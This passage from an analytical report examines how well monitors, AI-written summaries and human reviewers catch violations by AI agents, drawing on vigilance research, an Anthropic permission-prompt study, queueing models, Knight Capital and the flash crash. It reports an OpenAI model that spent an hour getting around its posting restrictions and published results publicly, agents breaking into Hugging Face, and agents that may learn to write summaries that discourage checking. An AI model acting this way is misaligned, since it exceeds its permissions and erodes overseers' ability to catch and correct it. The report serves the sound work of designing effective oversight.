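| Aimed at kinds of information that reports often lose | 5,694 | 60.2% |

The improvement is large, but the best summaries were more than three times as long as the free-form ones, and longer summaries use up the reviewer time that summarising is supposed to save. Fixed fields don't guarantee accuracy either. When Chu required a section on approvals, about 6% of one model's notes still contained restrictions that nobody had imposed, compared with an estimated 7% without that section. A summary also needs an open field for anything else that looks wrong, because designers can only create fields for harms they expect.

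### Two summaries and random checks

The company could also have two models summarise each session separately and send reviewers the sessions where the summaries disagree. As with two monitors, the benefit depends on how often both models fail on the same session. If each left out something important 2% of the time, both would fail on 0.04% of sessions if their failures were independent, but on about 1% if the correlation were 0.5.

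Chu used two copies of Claude to judge whether agents' notes contained unsupported claims. The copies agreed with each other almost perfectly but much less with a human reader, and Chu warns that agreement between copies does not show that they are right. Using different models, or giving each copy different inputs, would be a better check.

Either arrangement doubles the cost of summarising and creates more work for people. If each summary independently had a 2% chance of being defective, exactly one of the two would be defective in about 390 sessions a day. Reading those sessions in full would take almost all of the team's time, and disagreements that came only from wording would add more.

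Checking a random sample of summaries against the original sessions takes less time. Reading 20 complete sessions a day and comparing each with its summary would take about four of the team's 80 hours. The sample should include sessions whose summaries look harmless, which reviewers following Anthropic's procedure would not normally open. If 2% of summaries were incomplete, reviewers would find one about every two and a half days, which is often enough to notice if summaries became much worse.

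These checks would still provide almost no evidence about whether summaries capture violations, because 20 random sessions a day would include a real violation only about once every 500 days. The company could measure this directly by planting known violations in test sessions and having reviewers read only the summaries. If reviewers could recognise 30 of 40 planted violations, summarising would be losing about a quarter of them, even if raters found 98% of ordinary summaries complete.

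## How well people judge what reaches them

At the end of the pipeline, a reviewer at the hypothetical company opens a flagged session, reads a summary and part of the log, and decides whether the agent did anything wrong. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s, in people who watch radar screens, search luggage and read mammograms, and have identified several ways it fails. There is much less evidence about people who supervise AI agents, though Anthropic published a large experiment in August 2026.

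### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators watched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a blank circle, advancing the same distance every second, except that 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Participants had to report each skip, which occurred in about one movement in 100.

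According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it completely. A telephone message after an hour urging participants to try harder also sharply improved accuracy. But participants did no better when Mackworth warned them to be especially alert while an aircraft passed through a supposed danger zone.

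Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking.

Approval prompts are like Mackworth's clock in that they are short, repetitive and almost always harmless. Reading a session log is less like it, because the text stays on the screen and the reviewer sets the pace. In some experiments with complicated displays, performance barely declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. So fatigue is probably a bigger problem for someone approving an agent's commands than for someone investigating a case.

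### Rare violations

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked participants to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, participants missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

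The company's monitor flags 90% of violations, and about 0.9% of the sessions it flags contain one. If reviewers missed 30% of the violations they saw, the company would catch 63% of all violations (90% × 70%).

Reviewers could be worse at catching unusual kinds of violation. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game about airport security. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If the company's violations fell evenly into ten kinds, each kind would appear in about 0.09% of flagged sessions.

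These rates may not carry over to people reviewing AI logs, because a miss in a game harms nobody and reading logs differs from searching pictures. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, so training does not remove it.

When targets are rare, people are less willing to report one and look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. Habit may also contribute, since someone who keeps pressing the same key for "nothing there" can press it before finishing the search. In one set of experiments, letting people correct their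 last answer eliminated the effect of rarity. But *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later work in which this helped only marginally when the search was difficult, as a search through 200 actions would be.

The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms.

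Planting known targets in the work, with feedback after each, has since helped too, but mainly with the kinds of target planted. Planted test cases could therefore improve the company's reviewers as well as measure their performance, provided the cases cover the violations the company cares about. Even then, adding a second reader may be as worthwhile. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

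### When most alerts are false

Reviewers who dismiss alerts too readily may be responding sensibly to what they have learned. Let p be the precision of the alerts. Let R be the likelihood ratio of what the reviewer finds in a session. Escalating a harmless session costs a, and dismissing a violation costs b. The odds of a violation after reading are R × p/(1 − p), so escalating has the lower expected cost when

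R > ((1 − p)/p) × (a/b).

At the company, (1 − p)/p is about 111. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed violation, a reviewer should escalate only when the evidence is at least 111 times as likely with a violation as without one. If a missed violation is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, barely suspicious evidence is enough.

The company presumably considers a missed violation far worse than a false escalation. The reviewer may experience the opposite, because a false escalation annoys a colleague the same afternoon, while a missed violation may never come to light. Even an attentive, well-trained reviewer who weighs only those consequences will dismiss all but the most blatant cases.

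Experiments confirm that people adjust in this way. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 study by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, participants were more reluctant to report one, so they missed a larger share of those that appeared but raised fewer false alarms.

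Cutting the monitor's false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the factor of 111 to 11, as long as recall stayed the same. Violations would also make up a larger share of the sessions reviewers read, so fewer false alarms could make reviewers more accurate as well as saving them time. Training can help too. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals had become rare.

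### Deference to the machine

Reviewers at the company have usually seen the monitor's score and an AI-written summary before they judge a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two biases that this encourages. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own.

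Suppose a summary wrongly describes a violation as harmless. The reviewer accepts the summary without checking the log 80% of the time, and notices the error 70% of the time when they do check the log independently. The chance of catching the violation is then 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. Improving the reviewer's skill would help little unless they also checked the log more often.

Experienced software developers defer to agents as well. Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most used agents daily. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning.

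Some developers trusted agents most when they were least able to check the agents' work. One accepted an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library because they had no way to judge it, and another released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. A third gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes.

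Others were much stricter. One developer read and approved every line, arguing that colleagues rely on engineers to know exactly how their code works. Developers also reviewed changes to old, complicated software more carefully than prototypes. Most gave their agents small tasks, which made it less risky to skip live monitoring, but agents now work alone for longer. The interviews show that some skilled developers have these habits, but they don't show how many errors get through.

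### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the job it leaves them, which is to step in when the machine fails. The better the machine handles routine work, the less practice people get and the less they know about what it is doing. Yet when a rare failure occurs, they need both expertise and full awareness of the situation.

Reviewers at the company are in this position. The monitor has already cleared the easy cases, and agents do the work from which people once learned what normal activity looks like. Many of the remaining sessions are ambiguous, and almost none contain a violation.

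Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities people need to supervise them. They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while a longer plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This shows why adapting is harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It relies partly on the developer interviews, with which it shares an author, and on people's own accounts of losing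 concentration.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

The most direct evidence comes from the study that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

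The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
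| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. They were least useful where the classifier failed, much as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like Mackworth's result, but other explanations are possible. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

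The study had more than a thousand testers, so chance cannot explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear how well the result represents ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been careless. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was about to make auto mode the default.

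The commands probably favoured the classifier too, because they were plainly dangerous and auto mode's known weakness is judging whether the user agreed to an action. Developers working on their own code know what they intended, but the testers did not have that advantage. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, auto mode allowed 81% of unauthorised actions on ambiguous tasks, but the test did not measure what people would have done. Anthropic's study is therefore strong evidence that a classifier beats a distracted person at stopping obviously dangerous commands. It provides little evidence about subtler violations, or about a trained reviewer with 12 minutes and a log. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

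### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure alone cannot establish this. If only one prompt in 100 were for something unwanted, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. The comparison with plans is also ambiguous, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. The important measure is how many bad requests people approve, which can only be found by using requests known to be bad.

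Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, while the testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous ones. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people notice some dangerous commands and miss most of them.

The number of users who avoid the prompts is better evidence of impatience. About 62% of users have at some point switched permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

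Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session caused and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented no serious harm.

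### Article 14 and Green's objection

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human judgement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Like the logging duties in Article 12, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists what the Act requires an overseer to be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The Act also expects overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

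These duties require the provider to make oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people with suitable training and authority, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't clearly oblige the organisation to carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. They also doubt that two assumptions behind the article hold for agents: that people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens, and that they can stop or reverse what it does.

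Ben Green, an American scholar of algorithms in government, raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that people generally cannot perform the oversight that such policies expect of them. On his account, a legal duty of oversight does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame for injuries from those who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. Going by Anthropic's experiment, an organisation could truthfully report that a person had approved every command, even though people like those testers would have let through 86% of the dangerous ones.

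The best reply is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so having someone present is not enough. A regulator could require a provider to show how many planted errors its overseers catch, and a provider whose overseers caught 14% would struggle to claim compliance. A person with the authority to stop a system is also useful after a complaint or an accident, when they don't have to spot a rare problem unprompted. Removing the oversight duty would not make organisations more cautious about what they adopt, and it could leave nobody with the authority to stop a system.

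This reply works only if regulators demand such evidence before a system goes into use, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. Green similarly proposes that institutions should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the law can treat untested human oversight as a safeguard than about whether people should oversee AI systems.

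### Changing the reviewer's task

The evidence for rest is the strongest. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Reading the 101 sessions that the monitor flags each day takes the company about 20 hours. Ten reviewers could each do two hours in half-hour blocks, with other work in between. Two or three full-time specialists could cover the same queue, but it would take up their whole day. Sharing the work gives each reviewer less experience, since a real violation would reach each of them only about once in 11 working days.

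Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions also looks promising. At the company, people would make 200 decisions per session if they had to approve every action, but only one if they approved the agent's plan. Anthropic's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests, which suggests that they engage more with plans but doesn't show that they catch more harm. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. This suits changes people can undo, but actions such as deleting customer data or sending money still need a check beforehand.

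Larger decisions, such as approving a whole plan or batch, also have drawbacks. Agents depart from their plans, so approving a plan protects the company only if software checks that the agent's actions match it. A batch can also become too big to read. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* broke work into small pieces partly to keep it reviewable, and they felt they had to reread everything whenever an agent made a correction, in case it had changed something else.

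Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, although they note early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Searching 200 actions with no guidance would also slow the company's reviewers. The software could instead show them the relevant part of the log while hiding the score and the summary's conclusion. This would still save most of the time, though reviewers could infer from the choice of passage that something there looked suspicious.

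The company could test whether seeing the monitor's verdict first sways reviewers by using sessions whose correct verdict it already knows. Half the reviewers would see the monitor's verdict first, and the other half would see the log first. If those who saw a wrong verdict first agreed with it much more often than the others, seeing it first would be misleading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse this kind of record to rate staff. Reviewers who knew that disagreeing with the monitor counted in their favour might start disagreeing just to get credit.

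## Delay between an action, an alert and a stop

A reviewer who judges every case correctly can still be too late. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in 30 minutes. At that speed, a 200-action session at the hypothetical company lasts just under 17 minutes, so a decision that takes half an hour comes after the session has ended. It can only prevent later events, such as another session that uses the same stolen password.

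### The parts of the delay

The time between a harmful action and a stop has five parts. The table gives invented but plausible times for the company.

| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor scores the action and raises an alert | 5 minutes |
| Queue | The alert waits for a free reviewer | 10 minutes |
| Judgement | The reviewer reads the case and decides | 12 minutes |
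| Authority | The reviewer finds someone who may stop the agent | 20 minutes |
| Execution | An engineer ends the session and revokes its access | 3 minutes |

The total delay is 50 minutes, during which an agent that is still running takes 600 actions. A monitor twice as fast would prevent only 30 of those actions, whereas letting reviewers stop agents without asking for approval would prevent 240.

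Organisations can decide in advance who has the authority to act. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an agent's activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. To carry out stops faster, it is building software that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Without such a tool, responders might have to find and end each run separately while the others continued.

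### Waiting in the queue

The queue is the part most sensitive to workload. The simplest model in queueing theory treats the whole team as one server that works around the clock and handles one case at a time, with random arrivals and service times. Let λ be the average number of cases that arrive in a day and μ the number the team can handle. The server is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and the probability that n cases are waiting or under review is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The average number is therefore ρ/(1 − ρ). By a result called Little's law, this number equals λ times W, the average time a case spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives

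W = 1/(μ − λ).

W includes both the wait and the review. The chance that a case takes longer than a time t is e^(−t/W). The last column below uses this formula for a team that can handle 400 cases a day.

| Cases a day | Capacity used | Average time in the system | Agent actions in that time | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% | 14 minutes | 173 | 12% |
| 380 | 95% | 72 minutes | 864 | 66% |
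| 399 | 99.75% | 1 day | 17,280 | 98% |

Going from 300 cases to 380 adds 27% to the work but makes the delay five times as long. All three rows satisfy the condition V × L ≤ C from the first section, so a team can have enough capacity and still be a day late. Having reviewers idle for a quarter of the time keeps the delay short, and a manager who fills that time with more cases will lengthen it.

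Most of the model's simplifications make it too optimistic. The biggest problem is that the company's reviewers work only eight hours a day. If 300 cases arrived evenly over 24 hours, 200 would be waiting when the reviewers started work, and clearing the backlog would take more than five hours. The average case would wait about seven hours instead of a few minutes. Spreading the reviewers over three shifts would remove most of that wait, but a person would still take 12 minutes to review each case, compared with 3.6 minutes for the model's imaginary server.

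Real alerts also come in bursts, which lengthen the queue. But the one-day figure is a long-run average that would take years to build up from an empty queue. Reviewers can take the most severe cases first, which shortens the wait for those cases but lengthens it for the rest, including any serious violation that the monitor scored too low.

Reducing false alarms shortens the delay more reliably. The company's monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags about 101 sessions a day, and at that volume the modeled delay averages less than five minutes.

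### Blocking, pausing, alerting and undoing

An organisation can respond to a suspicious action before it happens, while the session is running, or after the damage is done.

| Response | What the agent can do first | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action until a check clears it | Nothing, if the check catches it | A refused action and a retry |
| Pause the session when an alert fires | Everything up to the alert | Work stops until someone reviews the case |
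| Alert a reviewer while work continues | Everything up to the reviewer's decision | The reviewer's time |
| Undo the changes afterwards | Everything in the session | Good work lost in the reversal |

Blocking gives the best protection but slows every action it checks. If a check took two seconds, checking all 200 actions would lengthen a session from about 17 minutes to 23. Checking only the ten most dangerous would add 20 seconds. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a selective check called auto-review. Another model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, then blocks risky ones or asks the user.

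The choice between an alert and a blocking check should depend on whether anyone can reverse the action. If an agent edits a file under version control, an alert while work continues is usually enough, because a developer can restore the earlier version. Sending customer records to an outsider needs a blocking check, because nobody can recall the records afterward.

Some actions that look reversible can't be undone. OpenAI describes a model that took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, found one, and posted the results on the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited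 it. The time to intervene was during the hour of searching, when a monitor that could pause the session might have stopped the model.

### The cost of false stops

Pausing every suspicious session sounds cautious, but most alerts are false. Let p again be the precision of the alerts, D the average irreversible harm that a real violation would cause before a reviewer finished the case, and c the cost of a false pause. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

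D > ((1 − p)/p) × c.

At the company, D must be more than about 111 times c. If a false pause costs $5 in delayed work, pausing is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent averages more than about $550. The harm from an agent editing files under version control is well below that. An agent with access to the customer database could easily do more, which would justify a pause even though more than 99% of alerts are false.

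After a false pause, the agent waits until someone reviews its case, so the time lost depends on the queue. The queue model implies that the company's 100 false pauses a day would waste about eight hours of agent time in total if reviewers were available around the clock, but about 600 hours if they worked only the day shift. A company that does not staff its queue at night will therefore lose a lot of agent time if it pauses agents on weak evidence.

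A stop can also do damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases might leave both incomplete. Unless the danger is immediate, it is better to pause the agent when its work is in a consistent state.

OpenAI faced the trade-off between safety and interruptions when it restored limited internal access to its long-running model in 2026. If its whole-session monitor detects a problem, it pauses the model and alerts the user, who may resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards, but it gives no rates for false or missed stops.

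Sending the alert to the user avoids a central queue and gives the decision to someone who knows the task. But the user also wants the task finished, and could approve the paused action reflexively, as described in the previous section.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Long before AI agents existed, financial markets had to deal with software that acted faster than people could supervise it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, sent faulty orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what went wrong.

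Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code. When orders with that setting reached the missed server, the old code sent orders repeatedly because it did not detect that it had already bought or sold enough shares. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at about 1,500 a second.

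From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and reported an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old code. The market opened at 9:30, which gave staff almost an hour and a half to find the problem. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that including the messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

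After the market opened, senior staff did notice an unusually large position building up in one account. Detection by a person was therefore fairly quick, but the later parts of the delay were not:

- The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.
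- Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that would stop orders.
- It had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

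The eventual loss works out to about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. Disconnecting the router first and diagnosing it afterwards would have been much cheaper, though that is easier to see in hindsight. The router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so a mistaken shutdown would also have been costly, and staff had no rule for when to accept that cost.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

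The best-known example of an automatic stop comes from 6 May 2010, when US share prices and stock-index futures fell more than 5% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), describes a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange that covered the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

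Many traders place stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order. The exchange's software pauses trading when a series of these orders would push the price more than six points from the last trade. At 2:45:28 that afternoon, it paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

Terrence Duffy told Congress that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second just before trading paused (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). During the pause, traders could change or cancel their orders and enter new ones at stated prices, but the exchange matched no trades. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

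Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in crediting its software. He also mentions that several firms resumed buying around the low, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news.

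The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return. It did not remove the source of the selling. One large trader sold 75,000 E-mini contracts that afternoon, and Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, notes that half of those sales came after 2:45, while the price was recovering.

The pause also covered only one market. According to Berman, an SEC official, hundreds of individual shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less, while the E-mini recovered. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell by as much as 36%. Trading firms' own automatic pauses began at different times, and many firms withdrew because they could not tell whether prices were real or a data error. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but together they left the market with too few buyers.

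Exchanges later cancelled trades in securities that had fallen at least 60% from their 2:40 price. This helped people who had sold for almost nothing, but not those who had sold Procter & Gamble, which fell by much less than 60%. The regulators' staffs wanted the rules for deciding which trades to cancel to be more consistent and predictable.

Regulators have since extended automatic pauses to individual shares. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the current system, which sets a band of permitted prices around each share's recent price. If the best available offer or bid reaches the edge of the band, a 15-second limit state begins, so a brief problem can clear up without a full stop in trading. If traders do not execute or cancel the order responsible in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

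### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's experience applies fairly directly to language models. With either kind of software, an organisation should send warnings to people who know they are responsible for them, connect its limits to a mechanism that enforces them, and decide beforehand who can stop the system. An agent that acts once every five seconds is thousands of times slower than Knight's router, so people have more time to respond. But a single command can delete a database, and a company may have many agents running at once.

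The five-second pause is harder to apply to AI agents. The exchange could calculate exactly how the next orders would move the price and compare the result with a fixed limit, but no similar formula shows whether an agent had permission to use a password. Some limits on agents are easy to check, however, such as how many files an agent may delete, how much it may spend, or how much data it may send outside the company. Crossing one of these limits could pause the agent immediately, without a language model or a reviewer.

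The pause also helped because thousands of traders were watching and could respond within seconds. If the hypothetical company paused an agent for five seconds, its reviewers would not have opened the case before the agent resumed. A pause for an agent has to last until someone has looked at the case or another automated check has cleared it.

The E-mini traded on one exchange, which could stop all trading in it. An agent, however, may have started jobs on other machines or passed work to other agents. These can continue after the agent's session stops, much as individual shares kept falling while the E-mini was paused. To stop all the activity, the company would have to revoke the agent's credentials and find everything it had started.

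### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two weeks after on-call staff had advised that a related evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI then introduced response rules for its research workloads. Its monitors now notify security and research staff, and the goal is to do so within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.

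OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It is also working on software that would automatically terminate an evaluation if the people paged did not respond quickly.

These rules reverse the burden of proof. In many organisations, an agent continues unless someone can show that it is doing harm, but under OpenAI's rule it stops unless someone can show that the alert is false. Suppose that after half an hour a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance of a real violation. The agent must pause because the reviewer can't conclusively dismiss the alert, even though a 20% chance is not enough to prove a violation. Automatic termination would also stop the agent if nobody answered the alert, whereas Knight's system kept running while 97 emails went unread.

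The rule also means that a backlog of alerts interrupts work. Normally, agents at the hypothetical company continue working while alerts go unread. If the company applied a 30-minute limit to every case from the moment it arrived, about 12% of cases would exceed the limit at 300 cases a day, and 66% at 380. At the higher volume, the company would have to pause about 250 sessions a day, almost all of them harmless. Managers would then have an immediate reason to hire more reviewers or improve the monitor, but they might also be tempted to raise the alert threshold or hurry reviewers into dismissing cases. Restricting the rule to the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does, reduces the number of pauses but makes the rule depend on the monitor assigning the right severity.

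Even if staff meet both 30-minute targets, an hour can pass between when the monitor detects a problem and when the agent is paused. In that time, an agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions. Knight's faulty trading lasted only 45 minutes. The rules therefore suit harm that builds up over hours, but they cannot replace blocking checks for harm that takes seconds. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested from the July incident.

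OpenAI does not say how much evidence "conclusively" requires, so much also depends on how staff interpret it. The research staff who receive the page may want the experiment to continue, and after many false alarms they may become quicker to dismiss the next alert as false. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal would help, as would requiring approval from someone outside the research team.

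OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-running model. This is modestly encouraging evidence for the monitor that pauses sessions, although OpenAI might also have missed any circumvention that the monitor missed. The 30-minute rules are newer, and OpenAI announced them without figures on how often staff meet the targets, how many alerts lead to a pause, or how many of those pauses are unnecessary.

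An organisation can test such rules with an unannounced drill. Engineers could plant a violation in a test session at three in the morning and count how many actions the agent takes before it stops. They should run the drill several times, including once when the person on call does not answer and once when the alert is ambiguous, because the default matters most in those cases.

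## What random and targeted samples can find

The responses described so far all start with an alert. If a violation raises no alert, reviewers can find it only by reading the session, and the hypothetical company's reviewers can read only 400 of each day's 10,000 sessions. The violations they find depend on how the company chooses those 400. We assume for now that reviewers recognise every violation in the sessions they read.

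### The chance of seeing a violation

Let p be the share of sessions that contain a violation, and let reviewers pick n sessions at random. Each session is harmless with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample includes at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the company, p is 0.0001 and n is 400, which gives 3.9%. The reviewers will find nothing on about 24 days out of 25, even though one violation occurs per day on average.

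The same formula shows how little a clean sample proves. The highest violation rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume it never happened. The paper gives the rule as a 95% upper limit for samples larger than about 30.

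After 400 clean reviews, the company's upper limit is 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 75 times the true rate. A manager could truthfully report that a full day of reviewing found no violations, even though that result is compatible with 75 violations a day.

The 0.75% is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. If the company split its 400 clean reviews evenly among ten departments, each department's limit would be 7.5%. Averaging those limits would give 7.5% for the whole company, ten times the limit from the same 400 reviews taken together.

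*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) calculates how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. In these audits, researchers must explain AI-assisted work to an auditor without help from AI. The last row of the table applies the formula to the hypothetical company.

| Share of items with a failure | Reviews for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
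|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.01% (the company) | 6,900 | 23,000 | 46,000 |

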